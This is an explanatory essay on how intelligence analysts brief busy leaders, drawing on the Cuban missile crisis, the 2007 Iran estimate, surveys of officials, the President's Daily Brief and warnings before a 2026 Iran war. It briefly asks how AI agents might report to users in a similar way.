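# How intelligence analysts brief busy leaders, and what AI agents could take from their practice

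## Analysts, leaders and the documents that pass between them

Intelligence analysts are government specialists who study secret and public information, mostly about foreign countries and armed groups, and tell political leaders what is probably true and what may happen next. The leader an analyst writes for is called the principal, and is the person who makes the decision, such as a president or a minister. The principal receives an assessment, which is the analyst's judgment, rather than the raw reports it is based on, such as an intercepted call, a satellite photograph or an agent's account of a meeting. An analyst may work for months on a question that the principal has only a few minutes to consider. The United States has declassified a good deal of material about this practice, so many of the best-documented cases are American.

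In late 2006 the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies, decided to update its earlier work on Iran's nuclear program. *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013) reconstructs what followed. A nearly final draft was ready in June 2007 when new intelligence began to arrive. The analysts reviewed the old and new material together, partly because they worried that Iran had planted the new information. The finished document ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes. The heads of the agencies met to approve it on November 27, President George W. Bush heard a briefing on it the next day, and on December 3 the administration published the estimate's key judgments, the summary of main conclusions at the front.

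The public argument then focused on the opening clause, in which the analysts stated that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003. They used "nuclear weapons program" to mean weapon design and covert uranium work. Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which US sanctions policy was trying to stop, was still going on. The conclusion held up, and intelligence officials were repeating it in 2012. But most people saw only one clause from about a year of careful work, and many of them took it to mean more than it did.

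### From raw report to assessment

Raw reports do not add up to an answer by themselves, so the analyst has to infer how they connect. Petersen, a retired CIA officer, advises the agency's managers in *What I Learned in 40 Years of Doing Intelligence Analysis* to treat every source as an opinion, some more authoritative than others. Sources also cover only a small part of the picture, and they are not a scientific sample of it.

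On October 16, 1962, the photo interpreter Arthur Lundahl and the missile specialist Sidney Graybeal showed President John F. Kennedy pictures of military encampments in western Cuba. The transcript in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) records their reasoning. The pictures showed canvas-covered objects, 67 feet long, on trailers. Graybeal compared them with two Soviet missiles, one about 68 feet long with a range of 630 to 700 miles and one 73 feet long with a range of about 1,100 miles. A nose cone would add four or five feet, so if the Soviets had shipped the missiles with the cones off, these could be the longer-range type. The measured length was information, and whether the nose cones were attached was an assumption. The judgment about the missiles' range, and therefore about which American cities they could reach, depended on both.

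Lundahl also said what the evidence could not show. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked whether a hardened site near Havana might hold nuclear warheads, Lundahl replied that photographs alone could not settle it and that the atomic energy specialists might be working on a judgment.

### The documents

The President's Daily Brief (PDB) is a short, highly classified document for the president and a few senior officials. It grew out of a pocket-sized checklist for President Kennedy. *First Callers* (Treverton, 2013) describes a production day in about 1995. In the morning the staff chose items based on what readers had asked at that day's briefings, what the agency's secret sources had found and what the newspapers were leading with. Analysts drafted into the afternoon, senior officials reviewed the text from 8 p.m. and editors worked through the night. From about 6 a.m. briefers hand-delivered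 the printed copies to their readers and stayed to answer questions. An issue in those years ran to 9 to 12 pages. A single item is far shorter. The famous item of August 6, 2001, on Osama bin Laden's determination to strike in the United States, took up a page and a half (National Security Archive, 2004).

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), like the one on Iran, is slower and more formal. In the description that accompanies Iran Watch's *National Intelligence Estimate, Iran* (2007), the agencies call NIEs their most authoritative written judgments on national security, mainly about the likely course of future events. A national intelligence officer, the council's specialist for a region or subject, first circulates terms of reference. An analyst, often on loan from the CIA, then writes a draft. Each agency reviews it separately, and then representatives of all the agencies go through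 it line by line, a process called coordination. The Iran estimate took several rounds of coordination, each lasting several days. The agencies that had collected the intelligence also had to review their own sources, a step the council had added after its 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons turned out to be badly wrong. The agency heads give final approval, and the text records where they disagree.

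The same council also answers smaller questions, sometimes within hours. In *Why the director of national intelligence needs more than political loyalty*, Treverton recalls that the council produced about 700 analyses in his last year as chair, and that about 400 of them were replies to the national security adviser or a deputy.

Britain's nearest equivalent to the estimate is the Joint Intelligence Committee paper. The committee, which is part of the Cabinet Office, brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from policy departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. A central staff drafts the paper, the committee agrees the text, and ministers receive it as a common view.

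Analysts tell leaders a great deal by word of mouth. At a National Security Council meeting later in the week of the Cuban photographs, the intelligence briefing took the first twenty minutes, according to the minutes in JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026). Ray Cline, a CIA officer, summarized a report by two expert committees and the photographic center. In *Bridging the Intelligence-Policy Divide*, Barry, Davis and colleagues drew on about 20 interviews and three seminars with intelligence and policy officials. They generally favor oral presentation because the leader can ask questions and challenge a judgment. But speech leaves no permanent record, so people can later argue over what the briefer said.

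It is uncertain how much of the American system still works this way. Treverton wrote in June 2026 that it was no longer clear whether the president's briefings took place. In November, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was struggling to find analysts for the council because the CIA was reluctant to lend them.

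### Informing without recommending

Analysts inform leaders but do not recommend policy. US law requires national intelligence to be objective and independent of political considerations, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law concludes that analysts must describe reality as it is, regardless of what a politician or agency would like. The October 16 meeting followed this division of labor. Lundahl and Graybeal covered how many missiles there were and how soon the Soviets could fire one. Kennedy then turned to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who laid out the choice between a quick strike and a slower course of alerting allies and pressing Moscow.

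One reason for the rule is that a principal usually cannot check the analyst's work. An analyst who wants a particular policy has a motive to shade the evidence toward it, perhaps without noticing, and the reader is unlikely to notice either. Even the suspicion of bias does harm. Petersen observes that policymakers have agendas and tend to assume that analysts do too. After the Iran estimate, Bush wrote that he hoped the analysts had not been trying to influence policy, and John Bolton, his former ambassador to the United Nations, argued that if they had, they were out of line. Another reason is accountability, since the principal must answer for the decision, and policy officials already complain that analysts bear no responsibility for errors of judgment.

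In conversation, an analyst can easily cross the line from analysis into policy. Barry and colleagues point out that a leader who asks "What should I do?" is asking for policy advice. They suggest turning the question into one an analyst can answer, such as who in the other country needs convincing, or what would change a foreign leader's mind. Some leaders go further and discuss policy with their briefers. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld kept objecting that President Bush did this without the responsible cabinet members present. The problem grew in Bush's second term, when analysts, many of them young, began to brief him at length on single subjects. The White House then opened those sessions to cabinet members, depending on the topic.

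The rule can leave estimates incomplete. The Congressional Research Service (2008) notes that NIEs do not usually take account of the details of planned US actions. Yet Petersen found that information about US actions was quite often the most important and the hardest to get. An estimate of Iran's behavior that leaves out Washington's next move omits one of the main causes of that behavior. People have disagreed about how closely analysts should work with policymakers since at least 1949, when the political scientist Willmoore Kendall attacked the historian Sherman Kent for keeping them too far apart. The Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014) collects some fifty years of articles on the question. Many officials now ask for a compromise called "opportunity analysis", in which the analyst points out where the United States has leverage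 to advance a policy that the principal has already chosen.

Distance from policy protects analysts only while leaders respect it. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that US intelligence staff are learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent.

### Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets the rules for US intelligence analysts. The rules are based on a 2004 law and, according to the government's page on the *IC Analytic Standards*, date from 2007, were revised in 2015 and were approved again in June 2023. The directive requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and informed by all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must describe the quality of their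 sources, explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, weigh alternatives, and show why the matter is relevant to the reader. They must also argue clearly, say whether a judgment has changed, make judgments as accurate as the evidence allows, and use visuals where these help. To express uncertainty, they use a fixed scale of probability words and follow a separate rule on stating confidence.

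Two of the standards go further than their titles suggest. One requires analysts to say how a judgment would change if an assumption behind it proved false, as Graybeal did with the nose cones. Under the other, on accuracy, readers should come away with the message the analyst intended. The Iran estimate fell short of this second standard, even though its main conclusion was sound. The directive itself was part of the trouble, because opening with the halt in weapons work fitted its requirement to draw attention to a changed judgment.

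### Two tribes

Treverton describes intelligence and policy officials as two "tribes". Policy officials came to Washington to make a difference and have little time to do it; even a president can count on only four years, or eight with luck. They look for what could go right and tend to overrate how much US policy can achieve. Analysts usually look further ahead, watch for what might go wrong, and tend to assume that the world will stay much as it is whatever Washington does. So policy officials can take a sober forecast as obstruction, and analysts can dismiss the policy as wishful thinking.

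Leaders and analysts also communicate differently. Politicians rise by dealing with people and often work by talking, and presidents tend to trust their own reading of a foreign leader. Analysts work in writing, and a colleague who had spent half a career among the CIA's spies once told Petersen, half joking, that the trouble with analysts was that they "write things down". Petersen saw the point, because a printed judgment stays on the record for any congressional hearing, which gives its author good reason to qualify it.

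Some people move between intelligence and policymaking. George H. W. Bush had run the CIA before becoming president, and knew what to ask of a briefer. Still, Treverton holds analysts mostly responsible for making themselves understood, because intelligence is a service.

### Limits of time and limits of expertise

Leaders are short of both time and expertise, two limits that are easy to confuse. Petersen reports that the president's staff plan the day in five-minute increments. And no leader can be a specialist in uranium enrichment, Soviet missiles and every other subject that reaches their desk.

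When a leader is short of time, the analyst leaves out what the leader does not need, puts the conclusion first, and places the supporting material where a reader with another ten minutes could find it. George H. W. Bush needed little help beyond this.

Extra time does not make up for a lack of expertise. Kennedy's first meeting on the photographs lasted over an hour, and the president still could not have identified a missile from a shape under canvas. When asked how they knew what it was, the analysts pointed to its length, a reason a layman could follow. That evening, according to a transcript at Alpha History, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked again how they really knew. The CIA's deputy director, Marshall Carter, could only cite the latest reading of the pictures and the judgment of the analysts and the missile committee. To understand a judgment, readers who lack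 expertise need definitions, comparisons, the reason behind it and someone to question. When explanation is not enough, they need grounds for deciding whom to trust.

The two remedies conflict, because explaining takes time and cutting removes context. The Iran key judgments saved time by summarizing 140 pages. They did not state what every specialist knew, that the pace of any Iranian bomb depended on how fast Iran could accumulate fissile material, and that designing the weapon was the easier part. Without that fact, a reader could easily mistake a halt in design work for the end of the danger. Petersen advises making the complex comprehensible, which is "not the same as simple".

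AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps and report to a person, now put their users in a similar position. An agent may work for hours through material that its user has no time to read and could only partly judge. What should its report contain so that the user can still decide well?

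## What senior officials read, use and set aside

US intelligence agencies have surveyed their readers several times about what they read and what they think of it. *Surveying Intelligence Consumers* (1989), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, compares answers from 133 former Carter administration officials with answers from 234 Reagan officials, who replied in 1988. The respondents, who included Reagan's defense secretary Caspar Weinberger, held the rank of deputy assistant secretary or higher. They worked at the White House, the State and Defense Departments, and agencies that deal with international economics.

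The article's Carter figures almost certainly come from the survey described in the Intelligence Community Staff's *Intelligence User Survey* (1982), so the two documents count as one piece of evidence. A working group from several agencies sent a questionnaire to 155 officials in 1981. About 135 filled it in, and the group interviewed 35 of those.

### Hours and usefulness

The article estimates that senior officials spent two to eight hours a week on intelligence of all kinds. The table shows the share of officials who called each type of information useful, and the share of Reagan officials who spent at least an hour a week on it.

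| Type of information | Useful (Carter) | Useful (Reagan) | An hour or more a week (Reagan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current intelligence, such as daily summaries | 84% | 78% | 67% |
| In-depth studies, including NIEs | 72% | 74% | 39% |
| Newspapers, academic research and other outside material | 71% | 73% | 63% |
| Basic facts, such as biographies and troop strengths | 75% | 70% | 38% |
| Raw reports | 66% | 66% | 50% |

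The small differences mean little. The author treats any gap under ten percentage points as negligible. The two questionnaires also offered different answer choices, so the author had to regroup the replies, counting half of the 1988 "somewhat useful" ones as useful. The usefulness ratings vary little overall. Officials rated a newspaper about as highly as an estimate that had taken months to write, and more of them made time to read the newspaper.

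The author gives two reasons why officials keep up with the news first. They fear knowing less than their rivals about today's problem, and they need to know what Congress, the press and other departments are doing, which no intelligence agency covers. Style may matter too, since newspapers carry stories about people, while finished intelligence tends to be dense prose about abstract forces.

Later surveys found much the same. *2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch, 2013) asked national security officials from three administrations which sources were very important to their jobs. Classified reports came first at 66%, followed by newspapers at 64%. In March 2023, Katherine Kurata and a colleague at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security group, surveyed 86 current and former officials. For daily information, 29% relied on the news media and 23% on the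 intelligence agencies, but for the longer term the agencies ranked ahead of the media. These answers don't show which source officials would miss most if it disappeared, because a newspaper can be as useful as a secret report without being able to replace it.

Avey and Desch mainly wanted to know what officials get from scholars, who compete with intelligence analysts for officials' limited time. Two-thirds of the officials called studies of particular regions very useful, and 60% said the same of case studies of recent events, compared with 18% for quantitative analysis and 4% for formal mathematical models. Most used social science as general background, and 13% said its arguments applied directly to their work. Asked for an example of useless research, one official named any paper longer than 10 to 15 pages. Another couldn't think of an example because they didn't have time to read much.

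### The staff in between

Many officials never see intelligence as analysts wrote it. Over 80% of the Carter officials said their personal staffs screened some or all of it. Nearly 65% of the Reagan officials said their staffs summarized or edited it, and the author attributes the lower figure to a narrower question. Officials also came to rely more on their staffs to obtain intelligence. The share who asked their staff for it at least weekly rose from 55% to 65%, while the share who went directly to an intelligence officer fell from 44% to 21%.

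The 1988 survey asked why the staffs edited. Officials could give several reasons:

| Reason for editing | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| To reduce the length | 66% |
| To remove irrelevant material | 62% |
| To integrate other intelligence | 50% |
| To identify or emphasize support for current policy concerns | 50% |
| To improve clarity | 47% |

An analyst could do some of this work, such as shortening and clarifying the text, before the paper left the building. But cutting irrelevant material requires knowing what the principal is working on that week, and the principal's aide knows this far better than the analyst does. The aide usually knows less about the subject and may not see which caveat a judgment depends on. Emphasizing "support for current policy concerns" could mean picking out the paragraph that is relevant to a policy or the one that agrees with it, and the question did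 not distinguish between the two. The replies also came from the principals, who may not know everything their aides cut.

The most satisfied readers in the 1981 survey were officials who dealt directly with analysts rather than through their staffs or liaison officers. The Intelligence Community Staff compared how often officials used each channel with how much they said intelligence influenced them, and found the strongest link for direct requests to individual intelligence officers. Sixteen of the 35 interviewed officials mentioned the value of direct contact, and one was proud of being able to "reach into the intelligence organization, bypassing the bureaucracy". Cause and effect are hard to separate, because officials who already value intelligence are more likely to contact analysts directly.

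The 1989 article advises analysts to stop treating aides as an obstacle and to see them as their first or even main readers. It also recommends giving every assistant secretary a full-time intelligence officer, as military commanders have. Following this advice is easier than getting ten more minutes of a cabinet member's time.

### Speech, paper and screens

The article reports a strong preference for oral briefings. Of the Reagan officials, 37% liked them very much, compared with 28% for formal publications and 27% for papers written for individual officials. According to the author, this is because a good briefer can speak to one reader's concerns and take questions.

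The preference is weaker than it sounds, because the nine-point gap between briefings and publications is just under the author's threshold for taking a difference seriously. The gap came from the Defense Department and the economic agencies. State Department officials leaned the other way, 35% to 30%, as did White House officials, 47% to 41%, although only 19 of the latter took part. As the author concedes, many officials probably want briefings on some occasions and publications on others.

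Still, the CIA put little effort into oral briefings. In 1988 and 1989, 95 branch chiefs and experienced analysts estimated that these briefings took about 10% of their units' work, while periodicals, hardcover studies, the PDB and the more widely circulated National Intelligence Daily took over 60%. More than 80% of briefings answered a reader's request, compared with 20% of hardcover studies and 10% of items for the two dailies. The figure for the dailies is weaker evidence than the author suggests, since readers don't need to request a publication that arrives every morning. The criticism is stronger for the hardcover studies.

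Officials in 1988 had little interest in intelligence on video or on a computer terminal, which most of them had never tried. Interest in screens had grown by 2023. Kurata found that visual displays of data made up 3.5% of what officials received and 11.6% of what they wanted. More than half of the respondents still had to leave their desks to read any intelligence, and some had to go to another building, whereas they could read a newspaper at their desks.

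### Help with a decision

Only 7% of Reagan officials were dissatisfied with background intelligence on world affairs in general, and 11% with background intelligence on their own areas of responsibility. But 27% were dissatisfied with intelligence meant to support decisions. That share was 38% at the State Department and 30% at Defense, compared with 7% at the economic agencies, where liaison officers were more active.

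The satisfied majority may have given only mild approval. Fewer than half of the officials said they always sought intelligence before acting, though nearly all thought it might have helped. About 40% blamed time pressure for not asking, and roughly 30% said answers to their requests had sometimes come too late or not at all. In response to the survey's open question about how to improve the service, nearly half of the officials asked for something closer to their own needs, such as quicker replies or more personal contact, and about 15% asked for better substance.

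This complaint has persisted for decades. In 1981, 42% of officials said they received too little intelligence that responded to a policy question, and 34% said they received too little that made predictions. In 2023, respondents again named analysis of policy options and prediction as the areas to improve. It is unclear how many officials want better intelligence today, because Kurata reports the share as nearly a quarter of respondents in the summary but 73% in the detailed results.

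Some officials dealt with the problem by using other sources. In 1981, interviewers met a State Department official who preferred the department's own intelligence bureau because its reports were more pointed, and a Treasury official who trusted in-house analysts to know which issues mattered to Treasury. Other officials worked directly from intercepted communications and ignored the agencies' analysis. Readers also told the interviewers that they wanted analysts to do more than recite data and to show uncertainty, disagreement and speculation.

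The 1989 author wanted analysts to spend close to a third of their time following the policy process in Washington so that they could serve decisions better. The author acknowledged that policymakers could then more easily draw analysts into making policy. Kendall and Kent had earlier disagreed over the same trade-off.

### What the replies leave out

A smaller share of officials answer surveys than used to, at least in surveys that report a response rate. *Policymaker Surveys* gives the figures for a series run by the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary. The series began with Avey and Desch's survey. A second round in 2017 and 2018 drew 625 replies, and a third in 2022 reached far more people, but few of them replied.

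| Survey | People asked | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community Staff, 1981 | 155 | about 135 | 87% |
| Avey and Desch, 2011 | 915 | 234 | about 25% |
| TRIP, 2022 | 3,579 | 291 | 8% |
| Kurata, 2023 | 299 | 86 | 29% |

A low response rate skews a survey's results if the people who reply differ from those who do not, and officials who read intelligence closely are probably more willing to fill in a form about it. In the 2023 survey, 64 of the 86 respondents, or about 74%, said they spent at least half an hour a day on intelligence. If none of the 213 people who did not reply spent that long, the true share among everyone asked was 21%. If all of them did, it was 93%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone is not enough to locate the true share between them. The respondents were also people the project's staff already knew, and the form ran on a Google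 service that officials in secure offices often could not open.

Even a full set of replies would only record what officials say about themselves. Few senior people like to admit that they skip their reading, and former officials may remember the process as more orderly than it was. Officials may also report using less intelligence than they did because, as the Intelligence Community Staff warned in 1982, they may read an aide's memo without knowing that half of it came from the CIA.

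More seriously, none of the surveys here tested whether officials had understood what they read. An official who took the 2007 key judgments to mean that Iran had given up all its nuclear work could still have ticked "very satisfied".

### Unread, misunderstood, rejected or used

An official can leave an assessment unread, misunderstand it, understand it but reject it, or use it. These outcomes have different causes, so an analyst who confuses them will fix the wrong thing.

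*Policy and You* (Katz, 2019) describes how a paper goes unread, a scene Katz lived through many times as an official. An analyst spends weeks on a paper, gets it through every review and waits for a reaction. The office's briefer reports that most of the readers were in meetings all day. A few scanned the topic sentences, others skipped the brief entirely, and the next day's book is already full. Katz is describing working-level officials, many with as much training as the analyst. An analyst may have two or three weeks for a paper on one country's army, while an official may have two or three days, or a few hours, to draft options for all US support to that country. It helps these officials if a paper is shorter and arrives before the meeting.

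A misunderstood assessment is harder to detect, because the reader feels informed. The analyst has to find out what the reader took from it, and the easiest way is to be in the room.

Rejection is different because the principal can state the judgment, and perhaps the reasons for it, but still decides against it. The principal may have other information, accept the risk for the sake of something else, or doubt the analysts, perhaps after earlier warnings that came to nothing. None of these reasons is improper, since the decision belongs to the principal, but rewriting the paper will not change that decision.

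An assessment is used when it changes what a senior official decides or how the decision is carried out. This is hard to prove from outside. In *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary on the 2026 Iran war from the British defense institute RUSI, Lomas and Savill write that trying to link one piece of intelligence to one policy decision is often futile, because domestic politics, allies, the news and gut feeling also influence the decision.

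### The warnings before the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Accounts of the weeks before the attack describe intelligence President Donald Trump used, advice he seems to have misunderstood, and warnings he heard and set aside. Most of the detail comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times account, describes how Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented the case for war with Iran in the White House Situation Room on February 11. US analysts worked overnight to check his case, which they divided into four claims. They judged that the United States and Israel could kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbors. They thought the other two claims, that Iranians would rise up and that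 a new secular government would take over, were detached from reality. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, summed up the regime-change plans to Trump as "farcical".

This was a good briefing by the standards of the trade. It took one day, addressed the decision at hand, and separated what the president could expect to achieve from what he could not. Trump answered that regime change would be "their problem", and he remained interested in the two achievable aims. Later that month, intelligence that Khamenei and other leaders would meet above ground in daylight brought the attack forward. Trump and his advisers used intelligence to decide when and whom to strike, which RUSI's commentators see as the main pattern of the war. They think intelligence made the opening strikes possible but had little influence on whether to go to war.

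Days before the attack on Iran, Trump called Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, to the Oval Office and asked whether a full-scale assault was the right move. The Wall Street Journal described the meeting in an August 25 report, which Political Wire's *The Warnings That Came Before the Iran War* (2026) quotes. Gabbard reportedly said that killing Khamenei would probably bring in a more hard-line regime open to acquiring nuclear weapons. She also reportedly said that Iran would rush to close the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil, and would strike US forces and partners in the region.

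Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeatedly told Trump that they could manage any complications, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*, a summary of the same Journal article. Trump adopted their confidence and dismissed the warnings. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), another summary, adds that senior military leaders also warned him about casualties, weapons stocks and an overstretched force.

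By late August several of Gabbard's reported predictions had come true. Khamenei's son Mojtaba led the government, the Revolutionary Guard still controlled the country and was attacking ships in the strait, and the war, which Trump had expected to end within six weeks, had lasted almost six months.

The evidence for calling this a rejection is strongest on the Strait of Hormuz. In March the Journal had already reported, in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that Caine told Trump in several briefings how Iran might close the strait. Trump acknowledged the risk, then told his team that Iran would probably give in first and that the US military could cope if it did not. These counterarguments show that he understood the warning. The New York Times also reported that he assumed Iran would capitulate.

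Iran's attacks on the Gulf states are a less clear case. In mid-March Trump called them a surprise and claimed that "nobody" had predicted them. But a source cited in *Trump was warned of likely Iranian retaliation on Gulf allies, sources say* (Landay, Stewart and Banco, 2026) said the assessments had listed such retaliation as a possible outcome, not a certain one. Trump may have rejected the warning, forgotten it or never taken it in.

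On-the-record testimony from the agency heads settles only part of this. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Gabbard and Ratcliffe told the Senate Intelligence Committee on March 18 that their agencies had regularly briefed the administration on how Iran would respond. Neither would say what they had told the president. *Tulsi Gabbard won’t say whether she warned Trump* (Tucker, Klepper and Groves, 2026) reports that Gabbard refused to divulge internal conversations. Senator Mark Kelly was left asking whether Trump had known what would happen or had disregarded it. The later accounts suggest an answer, but officials describing a war that has gone badly have a motive to remember their own warnings as clear and firm.

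The accounts also disagree about Caine. In the Journal's version, he offered assurances. In the New York Times version, he took no side and kept repeating that it was not a military adviser's role to tell the president what to do. According to the Times, he would warn of a difficulty in one part of the operation and then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap precision bombs. Caine meant these as separate points, but Trump seemed to think the bombs solved the problem. If so, both versions could be right, because Trump could have mistaken a statement about what US forces could do for a promise that the war would go well.

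Gabbard had warned about what Iran would do, and Hegseth and Caine had given assurances that US forces could deal with it, so both sides could be right. A better-written assessment of Iran would not have tested those assurances, and analysts of foreign countries do not usually judge American capabilities. Gabbard was also outside the small group that planned the war. At the group's final meeting, on February 26, Ratcliffe spoke for the CIA about the gathering of Iran's leaders and offered no opinion on whether to attack.

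## The President's Daily Brief and writing for one reader

Nearly half of the officials in the 1988 survey asked for intelligence closer to their own needs. The US president gets this every working day in the President's Daily Brief. Although other officials also receive it, a small staff produces it for one reader and changes its length, layout, subjects and delivery time when a new president takes office.

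### A production day around 1995

In Treverton's account of the mid-1990s brief, work on the next issue began when the briefers returned from delivering the last one, by about 9 a.m. The staff at CIA headquarters asked them how each reader had reacted, and whether anyone had asked a question or wanted more on a subject. From the answers, the staff learned what their readers were working on, which no analyst could learn at a desk. But the answers were secondhand impressions, and a reader may be short with a briefer for reasons unrelated to the item. Thomas Fingar, who later supervised the brief, could find no pattern in the few sessions with the president that went badly, and suggested a stomachache as one possible cause.

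The staff then chose the items by weighing these reactions against new secret reports and the newspapers. This step left out nearly everything the agency knew. By Fingar's calculation, even a decade later the brief didn't have room for one item a year from each CIA analyst. The staff also favored fresh secrets over slow trends. John Podesta, President Bill Clinton's chief of staff, felt that the brief lacked any sense of what might happen a year ahead.

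The staff began looking at midmorning for people across the agency who could contribute. An analyst drafting an item could put a fragment of secretly collected information into context, but often had to cut the reasoning to make the item fit. Joshua Bolten, a chief of staff to George W. Bush, complained that items went from one small piece of evidence to a conclusion without the steps between, "maybe for purposes of brevity".

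In the evening the CIA's head of analysis and its director reviewed the draft, by secure fax at home if necessary. Review lets the people who will have to answer for the text read it first, but it takes time. In George W. Bush's second term, when several layers of reviewers read each item, an item could take most of a week, and even one on breaking news could take several days.

The night editors, not the analysts, wrote the titles. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, worried that a misleading headline might be the only part a reader remembered. The title of the August 6, 2001 item on bin Laden later caused more of a stir than its text. The editors kept revising overnight, so William Webster, who ran the CIA from 1987 to 1991, reviewed the draft at bedtime and spent the morning drive to the White House catching up on their changes.

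The briefers delivered the printed copies in the morning, sometimes in the reader's car. A briefer could add background or leave items out. John Hamre, Clinton's deputy defense secretary, was mildly dyslexic and read slowly, so his briefer picked out the most important items and talked him through them on the way to work. When a briefer could not answer a question, the agency supplied the answer later that day or the next morning. The briefers then drove back to headquarters, and the staff began work on the next brief.

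Readers' reactions to one day's brief shape the next, so if the staff misjudge what is relevant, they can correct it within a day. This feedback helps much less with mistakes about the world, because a reader who never asks about a country may be overlooking it, or the country may simply be quiet. New intelligence and the newspapers guarded against this, since either could add a subject to the list that no reader had raised. Treverton thinks nothing reveals the policy agenda better than readers' reactions and wants the agencies to set their priorities by them, though he admits that some of the keenest readers have pet subjects.

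### From Kennedy's pocket to Obama's tablet

By the summer of 1961, the Kennedy White House was receiving so many overlapping intelligence publications that it feared missing something important. General Chester Clifton, the president's military aide, asked the CIA for a single document that would fit in a breast pocket. According to the CIA's *The President's Daily Brief* (2015), a booklet released with about 2,500 declassified issues, the first President's Intelligence Checklist, dated June 17, 1961, had seven pages, with 14 short items, some briefer notes and maps. Engelsberg Ideas' *The US President's daily dose of intelligence*, by former CIA officer David Priess, adds that Clifton wanted conversational language without bureaucratic jargon, and that Kennedy read the first issue on a diving board between laps in a pool. Kennedy sent back praise and criticism, including an objection to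 the word "boondocks".

Lyndon Johnson did not much like the daily document the CIA had written for Kennedy. As vice president he had not known it existed, because when the CIA asked whether to include him, a White House official replied "Under no circumstances". After Kennedy's death Johnson relied more on a twice-weekly review that covered each topic in no more than three sentences. So the CIA redesigned the daily document, renamed it the President's Daily Brief and delivered the first regular issue on December 1, 1964. The new version kept the short items and added one or two articles, each a page long, with more analysis. The CIA delivered it in the late afternoon, and Johnson often read it in bed.

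Later presidents made their own changes. The table combines details from the CIA, Engelsberg Ideas, Treverton and an interview with one of Donald Trump's briefers.

| President | How the president received the brief | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Pocket booklet, through aides | A few in the White House, later also the secretaries of state and defense |
| Johnson | Short items and longer articles, on paper | Fewer than a dozen by mid-1965 |
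| Nixon | Ten pages or more on legal-size paper, through Henry Kissinger | At one point only Kissinger |
| George H. W. Bush | On paper, with a CIA briefer and an adviser present | About six |
| Clinton | On paper, often alone | About two dozen |
| George W. Bush | On paper while a briefer talked, with "deep dives" from 2007 | Six at first, more later |
| Obama | On a tablet | More than 30 by 2013, more than 50 by the end |
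| Trump, first term | By word of mouth, two or three times a week | More than 40 early on |

Tailoring the brief sometimes made it longer. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought the CIA assumed too much knowledge of Soviet weapons and had the agency add the background.

George H. W. Bush, who had run the CIA, read the brief with a working-level CIA officer present, usually joined by his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, or Scowcroft's deputy, Robert Gates. On the Saturday before the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, Bush read an item that called such an attempt very likely. He asked Gates whether to take it seriously, and Gates said yes and explained why. Bush already had the forecast in writing, but with Gates there he could also ask how much weight to give it. When the CIA predicted that Daniel Ortega would win Nicaragua's election, Bush bet the briefer an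 ice cream cone that he would lose. Ortega lost, and the briefer gave Bush the ice cream at their next meeting.

Clinton also began with daily briefings, but he soon stopped them and read the document when he had time instead. His first national security adviser, Anthony Lake, carried it in, and the briefers could not always tell whether the president had read it. The briefers regained access after 18 American soldiers died in Somalia in October 1993, though Clinton still had little interest in discussion. Lake's successor, Sandy Berger, thought the brief was too thin, "a short album of snapshots" that jumped from Bosnia to North Korea, so he also gave Clinton the State Department's more analytical *Morning Summary*. Berger believed Clinton would have read a brief three times as long. A very short text works when someone is in the room to explain it, but Clinton was reading alone and needed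 more of the explanation on the page.

George W. Bush wanted to meet the analysts who wrote what he read. According to Bolten, he often suspected bias in a piece and found it hard to get past that suspicion when talking to a briefer who had not written it. He also wondered aloud whether the analysts knew what worried him. So from early 2007 the White House held deep dives, which were longer sessions on one subject. Bush received a short paper the night before, and Michael McConnell, then director of national intelligence, estimated that he read it about 95% of the time. The analysts then came to the Oval Office to defend their work and explain what they did not know and what they were assuming. By September 2008 more than 200 analysts had taken part in almost 100 deep dives, and Fingar counted fewer than five failures. Fingar was judging his own service, but Vice President Dick Cheney, who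 received the briefings, called the sessions invaluable. They suited questions that could wait, since the staff scheduled them weeks or months ahead and the CIA rehearsed its people.

The CIA says Barack Obama began receiving the brief on a tablet in February 2014, while Priess says it was on tablets by 2013. The tablet version opened with a short text and offered video, graphics and links to more detail, so a reader with ten spare minutes could learn more without making the brief longer for everyone else. By the end of Obama's term, the staff produced three versions a day. The president and ten others received the most secret version, which included sensitive operational information. The staff removed more of this information from the versions with more readers.

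### Why officials valued the briefer

The 1988 survey found only a modest preference for oral briefings. Readers of the PDB, who had a briefer every morning, were much more enthusiastic about them. James Steinberg, Clinton's deputy national security adviser, said the relationship with the briefer was "about 75 percent of the value". He was less satisfied with the document, partly because it had to serve several audiences. General Colin Powell, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under the first President Bush, valued the briefer as much as the publication, because the briefer could get an answer from anywhere in the CIA within a day.

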